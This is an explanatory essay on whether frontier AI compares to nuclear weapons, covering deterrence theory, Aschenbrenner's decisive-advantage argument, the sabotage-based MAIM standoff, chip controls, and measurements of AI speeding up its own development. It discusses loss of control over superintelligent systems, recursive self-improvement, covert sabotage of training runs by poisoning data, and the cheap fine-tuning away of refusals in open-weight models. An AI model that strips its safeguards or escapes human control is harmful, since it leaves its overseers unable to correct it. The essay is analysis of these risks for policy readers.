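# Is frontier AI comparable to nuclear weapons, or are large language models a commercial fad?

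## What is being compared, and what makes a technology strategic

Political leaders, company executives and strategists often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. They mostly mean large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the stronger systems that developers hope to build from them. Critics answer that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a bomb. Some doubt that language models will matter much once the present wave of investment has passed. People on all sides tend to argue about three questions at once: whether AI resembles the bomb, whether it matters to the balance of power between states, and whether it will last.

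### How the comparison arose

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One is a 2015 study of the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb.

The idea reached the wider public in May 2023. On 22 May, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international authority for the most powerful future AI systems. It would inspect them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes, and limit their release. Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence declaration that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories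 included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

American officials then began comparing AI efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task, MeriTalk reported. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In November 2025, President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), printed in the Federal Register, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". By September 2026, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons judged in *The Manhattan Project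 Mindset* (2026) that the nuclear analogy had prevailed over some fifty others.

These statements compare different things. The 2023 texts concern the danger of systems that did not yet exist. Trump's order likens one national effort, a computing platform for scientific research run by the Department of Energy, to another. Neither the texts nor the order claims that a language model of the day could do what a bomb does. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes the "AI-nuke nexus", which concerns the separate question of whether armed forces should use AI inside nuclear command.

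### What nuclear weapons do

In a fission bomb, a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. This chain reaction takes place within about a millionth of a second. American scientists first tested such a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Hiroshima bomb, carried by a single aircraft, had a yield (the energy it released) of about 15 kilotons, equal to 15,000 tons of TNT.

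The hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, was a second jump. The first full test, in 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times Hiroshima. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), points out that the nuclear race reached the scale of danger now discussed for AI only with this weapon. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn estimated that war with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans, according to Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*. Comparing AI to the atomic bomb and comparing it to a thermonuclear arsenal are therefore very different claims.

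The number of nuclear states has stayed small mainly because the material for a bomb is hard to produce. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope used in uranium bombs, and a state must either concentrate it in centrifuges or extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Klyman and Piliero stress in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that few states have had the means to do this on an industrial scale, and that moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders is relatively easy to notice.

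The American monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Even before that, sole possession had not let Washington dictate terms: Stalin blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year from June 1948, when only the United States had the weapon. After 1949 the central idea became deterrence, which means preventing an act by making its expected cost to the other side exceed its gain. Suppose an attacker hopes to gain G, and the victim's retaliation would cost the attacker L with probability p. Then deterrence holds when

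p × L > G.

If the loss would be a hundred times the gain, a chance of retaliation just above 1% is enough to deter an attack. Both sides therefore worked hard to keep that chance, p, high enough. They put missiles in submarines and buried silos so that some would survive any first strike, and strategists called the result assured retaliation. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. The benefit, on the usual view, which the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2026) gives in *Why would anyone build it?*, was that direct war between nuclear powers became potentially suicidal. But the formula assumes that leaders weigh gains and losses soberly and that the victim knows who struck. A missile has a visible launch site, whereas the origin of a cyberattack can stay in doubt for months.

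The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, rests on a bargain. Five states that had tested weapons before 1967 kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any and accepted inspections by the IAEA in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so the bargain has mostly held. According to Hatz, a study led by the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping others out. An earlier American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed, in his account, because Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

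### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, a program shows the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The program then computes a score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the fragment that came next. Lower scores are better, so a probability of 0.25 scores 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then repeats this over trillions of fragments. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, and much of what resembles reasoning.

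A second stage turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the network on sample answers, on human ratings, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. Nobody writes out the finished model's abilities line by line. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports a warning from Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, that abilities can emerge in training without developers fully understanding what drives the system. A bomb designer, by contrast, understands what makes the weapon work. "Frontier models" are the most capable general models at a given date.

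On its own, a language model produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it writes a command, software carries it out (such as a web search or a change to a file), the result goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command. This can run for hours with little human input, but errors can accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a hundred steps will all succeed only about 37% of the time. Much of the recent progress in agents consists of making each step more reliable and getting models to notice their own mistakes. The loop matters to the nuclear comparison because it lets a model break into a computer itself, rather than only give answers that a person must act on.

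"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations needed for the first stage of training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments this comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single advanced chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years, and 10,000 such chips would need a little over two weeks. Hence the enormous data centres, and hence the interest of governments in who can buy the chips. Klyman and Piliero put the American and Chinese share of the world's relevant computing power, as of 2024, at more than two-thirds.

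Training a model produces a file containing its weights. Some developers keep this file on their own machines and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero note that further training on a modest amount of new data cheaply removes these refusals. Publication is also irreversible. Unlike a reader of a published bomb design, who would still need plutonium, someone who downloads model weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train.

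### Three senses of "comparable"

The most natural way to compare AI with nuclear weapons is by destructive power, and this is the comparison that needs the most evidence. A nuclear weapon destroys a city in seconds by a known physical process. Klyman and Piliero list among the differences that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. They also quote Elon Musk's view that AI carries a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, though it is unclear whether he meant existing systems or later ones. The harms that worry most people are indirect. Gibbons describes them as arising when individuals use a widely available model for malicious ends such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. *Today's AI Threat*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, because it expects uncertain disruption that cascades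 through global systems. This analogy is more careful but much harder to test, since almost any social trouble could count as part of a cascade.

In the second sense, a technology is strategic if it affects the balance of power by changing the outcome when states threaten, bargain or fight. AI could qualify without killing anyone. Governments talk as if it has this effect. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "a new track for major power strategic rivalry" in an article quoted in NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*. Some strategists apply the idea of deterrence to AI and suggest that rivals could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Yet most of the scholars in the review by Hatz decline to call the whole AI competition an arms race, because so much of what the competitors are building has nothing to do with weapons.

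The two technologies also differ in who controls them. The US government ran the bomb project in the 1940s and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas private companies lead in AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this contrast as decisive. The part of AI that states can control is the hardware, and several scholars treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium. The comparison is fair for training, because a large run needs thousands of chips and few suppliers make them. It is weaker after training. Hatz reports from this literature that chips give off no radiation to help an inspector find them, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart.

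A technology can score high in one of these senses and low in another. Electricity, for example, transformed the relative strength of states but is a poor weapon. Showing that AI is hard to control therefore does not establish how much damage it can do.

### Strategic technology, general purpose technology, fad

A technology is strategic if having it changes what a state can compel, deter or survive. The change must be specific, and it must hold against a capable rival that cannot easily cancel it. Large budgets and excited speeches do not show that a technology is strategic, since governments can be wrong about what matters. A technology can be strategic even when rivals also have it. The bomb stayed strategic after the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, because two rivals with the bomb behaved differently from two without it. A strategic technology also need not give its holder a decisive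 advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals without unacceptable losses. The Berlin blockade suggests that the United States lacked such an advantage even during its four-year nuclear monopoly.

A general purpose technology is used across most of the economy and improves as other inventions build on it. Electricity is the standard example, and factories gained most from it after engineers had redesigned them around electric motors. Evidence that AI belongs in this class would include regular use in many industries, and new products and ways of working that depend on it. A general purpose technology can also be strategic, because industrial strength wins long wars, but it changes the balance of power slowly and through the whole economy. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst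 possible outcomes, the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and earlier waves of computing in how it spreads.

A fad is a product that loses its users and funding once the novelty and subsidies end, and that has little lasting effect. Language models would be a fad if customers stopped using them when charged a price that covers the full cost, and if little of what they had done with the models lasted. A crash in share prices would not be enough to show this. Many internet companies collapsed after 2000, but people kept using the internet.

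With these definitions the main positions look like this.

| Position | What it claims | Who comes near it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable now | Existing systems already rival nuclear weapons in at least one of the three senses | Musk, on one reading of the remark in Klyman and Piliero | Existing systems add little to what armies and attackers could already do |
| Comparable only if much stronger systems arrive | The danger or the power lies in systems still to come | Altman and colleagues at OpenAI; the signatories of the Center for AI Safety statement | Progress stalls well short of such systems, or they arrive and prove manageable |
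| Strategic, but more like electricity than a bomb | AI shifts power gradually, through economies and armed forces | Makrehchi, in part | One state gains a sudden, decisive lead, or use stays narrow |
| A fad | Use and funding will fall away and leave little behind | Different critics hold separate parts of it | Use keeps growing at prices that cover costs |

Unlike the other positions, the fad position has no obvious single advocate. One critic doubts the profits, another the productivity gains, and a third the underlying method, and none has to accept the others' views.

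AI can be nothing like the bomb without being hype, though people often slide from the first claim to the second. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards fears of an AI takeover as overblown, yet in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) he names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and their information. That worry would make little sense if AI were a passing craze. Trump also dismissed warnings of catastrophe as alarmism and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but he declared "Whoever wins AI, wins!" in NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change'*.

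People also slide from discussing today's products to discussing future systems. In a 2023 post, Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI rated the risks of the systems then on sale as similar to those of other internet technologies, but called for something like a nuclear inspectorate for later ones. These positions are consistent, because a technology can matter before its products show it, as nuclear fission did in 1939, when it had no products. But physicists could tell from theory that a bomb was possible before they built one, whereas no accepted theory predicts what a language model ten times larger will be able to do, or whether scaling up the present method will lead to superintelligence. People who are confident that stronger systems are near, such as Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, rely on recent trends and on inside knowledge that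 outsiders cannot check.

Money does connect the two questions. Tooze traces how AI development drew first on the cash reserves of the big technology firms and then increasingly on Wall Street. If customers and investors withdrew, budgets for larger training runs would shrink, and stronger systems would come later or perhaps not at all. Governments could pay instead, as the congressional commission wanted in 2024, but funding would then depend on the technology's expected strategic value rather than its sales.

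## Why AI might shift power as the bomb did

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He claims at the start of its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". His claim is not about the chatbots of 2024 or today.

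### From automated research to military superiority

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems become able to do much of the work of AI researchers. (This partly concerns present models.)
2. AI research then speeds up so much that superintelligence follows soon afterwards. (Future models.)
3. Superintelligence speeds up science and engineering in general, weapons included. (Future models.)
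4. The leading state keeps both its lead and control of its systems for long enough to use them. (Future models.)

If all four premises hold, that state gains a decisive advantage. The argument needs all four, so someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the conclusion's probability at about 24%.

According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner puts the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman AI at about one year, because software is easy to copy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang illustrate the same mechanism by imagining 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. On paper, that equals a million researchers. They suppose that the whole effort might run only ten times faster than today's,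 which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

If AI made progress ten times faster, a country six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of progress at the old pace. According to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used this reasoning to claim that a lead of even months could bring overwhelming military superiority. He also expected AI to compress a hundred years of scientific discovery into ten.

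Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of advantage that faster science could give a state over a nuclear power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in everything short of nuclear war, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat their nuclear forces too. It might find submarines in a "transparent ocean", track mobile missile launchers, and shoot down any missiles its enemy launched. In the deterrence formula, these inventions all lower p, the chance of retaliation.

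For a nuclear first strike to be safe, AI would have to help the attacker stop almost every warhead the victim could fire back. If the victim has 1,000 warheads, and the attacker destroys 95% of them on the ground and intercepts 90% of the rest, five still arrive. The attacker would also have to trust a system that nobody had tried against a real arsenal. Subnuclear dominance looks much easier to reach than strategic monopoly, but only a monopoly would undo the bomb's effect on relations between great powers.

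Aschenbrenner doubted that the United States would keep its lead in AI unless it protected its laboratories better. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that it would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He wanted the government to take over the laboratories. Dubach observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that this proposal depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes, and AI that remains controllable.

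### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues share much of this view of the future but favor nearly the opposite policy. They reject the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the congressional commission on China recommended. They argue that satellites would easily spot the project's facility and that China would not wait for the United States to finish. If the project succeeded, China would face a dominant rival, and if the Americans lost control of their system, China might not survive. China would therefore have reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome it expected, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

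*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Its escalation ladder starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, in which a bribed insider or a hacker spoils the training data or degrades a training run. The next rungs are, in order, open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, missile strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities.

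Deterrence of this kind would not work on a terrorist group, so the strategy adds non-proliferation. States would track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft, and have companies block dangerous uses. The remaining part, competitiveness, is more conventional. It involves making chips at home, building drones, attracting foreign scientists, and writing laws for AI agents.

A game with invented numbers shows when the sabotage theory holds. State A leads in AI and chooses whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. State B sees A's choice, then chooses whether to sabotage A's project or wait. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

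| | B waits | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, −3 |
| A races | 10, −10 | −4, −3 |

If A races undisturbed, it gains dominance and B loses 10. If B sabotages the race, A loses 4 through wrecked equipment and lost time, and B loses 3 through effort and the risk of retaliation. B would therefore rather sabotage a race than wait. A foresees this and holds back, because 0 is better than −4, so no sabotage takes place.

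So far B always notices the race and the sabotage always works. Let d be the chance that B detects the race in time, and f the chance that an attack then stops it. If A is confident that its project would otherwise succeed, its expected payoff from racing is

10 − 14 × d × f.

A's expected payoff from racing falls below zero only when d × f exceeds about 0.71. If d and f are both 90%, A expects −1.3 and holds back. If both are 80%, which still sounds like good intelligence and a good plan, A expects +1.0 and races.

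B must also be willing to carry out the threat. Once B has spotted the race, attacking pays if

r × f × 10 > 3,

where r is B's own estimate of the chance that A's project would succeed if left alone. With f at 90%, B attacks if it puts r above a third. A government that thinks superintelligence is hype will therefore not attack, and a rival who knows this can race in peace. And if A would answer sabotage with war, so that attacking costs B 10 or more, then no values of r and f make the attack worthwhile.

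False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make holding back worse for A. If B attacks 40% of the projects that are not races, holding back is worth −1.6 to A and racing is worth −1.3, so A does better by racing.

#### Can a rival see the project?

Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite images to reveal undeclared ones, and they think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a state spy on most AI companies. But a data centre looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a successor model. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, had far better access when they studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 at the company's invitation. Much of what they saw still had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at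 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A foreign intelligence service would have to decide on a possible act of war using evidence of that quality.

The timing of AI development is also hard to observe. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

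Hendrycks and colleagues want states to supplement spying with inspections, using the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain them. Inspections would also help separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. An AI inspector might examine code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules, so that no secrets leaked. They admit that this is speculative.

#### Would sabotage work?

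A state could try to protect its data centre from attack by building it underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that construction would take three to five times as long, that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and that hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They add that no surface data centre can at present withstand hypersonic missiles. Their case that data centres are vulnerable is persuasive, but the target state's researchers would still know their methods after an attack, and copies of the weights might be stored elsewhere. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant and is their model for covert sabotage, did not end Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors claim only that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could postpone superintelligence, and they do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

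Covert attacks have another problem as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for a saboteur, but this also means A may not realise B has attacked, or may blame B for an ordinary bug. B also cannot reveal a secret way into A's computers without A closing it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each side make its general readiness to attack common knowledge and spell out the steps by which it would escalate. A would then expect attacks but still be unsure of f.

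#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack on its own territory, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires it to strike a nuclear-armed rival first, because of a forecast about software. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both countries got the bomb. These precedents suggest that great powers will tolerate a rival's dangerous new weapon more readily than MAIM requires.

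The paper's best reply is that there was no easy way to stop a bomb programme. Anyone who wanted to stop China's in 1964 had to consider sending bombers, but a training run can be stopped by corrupting some data. The paper considers missile strikes probably unnecessary, but recommends building data centres far from cities in case they happen. In the game's terms, the argument assumes that B can keep its cost near 3. The cost might well stay there for a quiet hack, but that is hard to believe for an attack that sets a power station on fire.

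Hendrycks and colleagues write that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening sabotage, "already describes the strategic picture" between AI superpowers. This is plausible as far as the means of sabotage are concerned, since states can already hack data centres. But the monopoly that would justify sabotage depends on future models, and the value of r is a guess.

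### Chips and uranium

Both deterrence and non-proliferation work better if a state can track the physical ingredients of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". There are two good reasons for the comparison besides the small number of suppliers. First, chips are physical objects, so officials can license sales, count stock and inspect sites. Second, the quantity of chips matters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests.

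Chips are even easier to control than enriched uranium in one respect, because engineers can build controls into them. A chip could measure the delay of signals from known landmarks, work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch itself off in the wrong country. It could also require regular renewal of a digital permit to keep running.

Controlling chips also remains somewhat useful after a model is trained, because the number of chips limits how many copies of the model can run. If power comes to depend on how many AI workers a country can run at once, a country with stolen weights but few chips would have a small AI workforce.

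The comparison with plutonium fails over time because the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls every year as researchers find better methods, while the quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly with better design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this fall, from a factor of 1.5 a year for the first stage of training in small models to a factor of 10 a year for the whole process. One estimate for the first stage at the frontier is a factor of 2.5, at which a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 640 in three years. At a factor of 10, it would need 10. The same paper cites an estimate that the total number of AI chips, adjusted for performance, doubles about every seven months. An inspector who could find every large cluster this year would later have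 to look for much smaller ones among many more chips.

Chip controls can therefore slow a rival at the frontier, but they are a poor way to permanently deny anyone a given level of capability. A two-year delay could still matter a great deal if the next few years determine who gets superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could shift power as the bomb did. In a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026, he objected to a relaxation of American export controls by comparing selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison makes sense as a claim about future models, since the chips could help China train and run systems much stronger than today's, but it is wrong if taken literally. A warhead can destroy a city, whereas a chip is one of many thousands of parts in a system that also needs power, data and skilled people.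 China is also an odd stand-in for North Korea, because it has its own nuclear weapons and its own AI industry. Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting the chips, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Aschenbrenner had to argue about automated research from trends. By late 2026 there were measurements, most of them from inside a single company.

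Models have become useful research assistants. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, which is much easier than thinking of a new study. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where a person works without AI, to level 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than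 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Around 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any given time.

The rise in six months is striking, but the index measures who does the work and is weak evidence of how fast it gets done. If AI did 26% of the tasks instantly and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also assessed itself, compiling the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

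METR's investigation addressed speed more directly, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and interviews with about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

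There are good reasons to be cautious about the figure of 1.9. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That may be true, but without those details outsiders cannot check the most important parts of the finding.

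In the METR report, staff with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but progress had only doubled. The two figures cover different periods, and the strongest model was new, so more of its effect may show up later. But people also overrate their own productivity, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

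#### Faster is not the same as self-sustaining

Premise 2 in Aschenbrenner's argument requires more than a doubling. Each improvement in AI has to bring about the next one quickly enough that progress keeps accelerating, even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, set out the condition. In simplified notation it is

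a + b × c > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The elasticity a measures how today's algorithms affect the rate at which people find better ones. It is usually below 1 because people find the easy ideas first. The elasticity b measures how more capable AI affects that rate, and c measures how better algorithms affect AI capability. If a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, then a + bc = 0.8, and the feedback from each gain is too weak to sustain the acceleration. If AI becomes a better researcher and b rises to 0.8, then a + bc = 1.04, and the feedback is strong enough to sustain it.

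The economists then apply rough real-world figures, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. On this calculation the loop is too weak, though they think it is getting stronger. A gain of 9% a point still multiplies research productivity by about 2.4 over ten points, so a company can see a large speed-up, of the sort METR found, while remaining below the threshold.

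The gap between 9 and 15 is not a reliable safety margin. The 9% rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the researchers who produced the estimate, calls the calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also predates METR's Anthropic investigation and is not fully independent of it, since Cunningham works at METR.

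*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) draws a similar distinction using a separate model, which borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and applies it to improvements. If each improvement leads to 0.8 of another in the next round of development, the chain totals five improvements and stops. If it leads to 1.1, the chain keeps growing, much as a chain reaction does in uranium. On this model, rapid progress can happen below 1, and a company can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, so benchmark curves alone would not show whether a company had passed it.

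Several things could hold the loop back. Trying out ideas takes computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Data could run short, or AI might lack the judgement to choose good projects. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. METR's researchers did not see significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

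Anthropic's position shifted within days of the METR report. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the next day the company told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. At the end of the month, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

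So the first of Aschenbrenner's premises now has real support, at least at one company. The premise of runaway progress is still unsettled. Mowshowitz suggests such progress could arrive within a year, but he calls the extrapolation behind that estimate naive.

Faster AI research would not guarantee a military advantage either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could improve much faster because software can check the answers quickly, while broad ones need data that nobody has. A model that is very good at tuning training code might still be no help in finding a submarine.

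## Why AI may be unlike a weapon

In the argument for a decisive advantage, AI is something a state acquires and then uses against a rival. Many specialists in technology and arms control reject that picture, though they still consider AI important. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no group of states can withhold an ingredient every builder needs, and that AI's value to a state increases incrementally. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the nuclear analogy adds that private companies build AI and that no event has yet made its dangers as clear as Hiroshima made the bomb's.

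### One weapon, many uses

Horowitz and Kahn expect AI's most common uses to be commercial, and expect armed forces to use it more for tasks such as supporting decisions than inside weapons. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as they point out, and most arguments about reactors involve worries about weapons.

AI is hard to ban because military and civilian users can run the same model. A treaty can forbid warheads without affecting hospitals or banks, but an army may schedule truck repairs with the same language model that a bank uses to answer customers. An inspector who found a copy of the model would learn almost nothing about what its owner meant to do.

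AI may also add to a state's power differently from a weapon. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a paper that compares AI to the marine chronometer, the telegraph and the stirrup. Jason Pruet led the team that wrote it, which included OpenAI's chief economist. The chronometer made warships more useful without being a weapon itself. It let sailors work out their longitude, so fleets could operate in waters where they had been helpless. The comparison is striking because the paper came from OpenAI, whose leaders did much to popularise the idea of an atomic-style inspectorate for AI.

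Generally useful technologies can still be harmful. People use chemistry to make both fertiliser and nerve gas. Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the worry that AI might teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction, though they call it uncertain. They answer that many things make such weapons easier to build, including more people with physics doctorates, and that governments don't regulate degrees as they do weapons. This is one of their weaker points, because a company can release a new model to millions of people in an afternoon, whereas it takes years to train one expert through a doctorate.

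Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers the nuclear comparison to comparing AI with electrification. He points to systemic risks, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Most of these describe how people behave around a new technology, and at least the speculation applies equally to the railways.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

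If AI works more like a chronometer than a warhead, the state that invents it need not be the one that gains most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the bigger gains come from diffusion, the spread of a general purpose technology into ordinary use across many industries. He disputes the common view that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting most of the profits while its lead lasts. In his view, diffusion takes decades and depends much more on large numbers of competent engineers, shared technical standards, and close ties between universities and firms than on a few brilliant laboratories.

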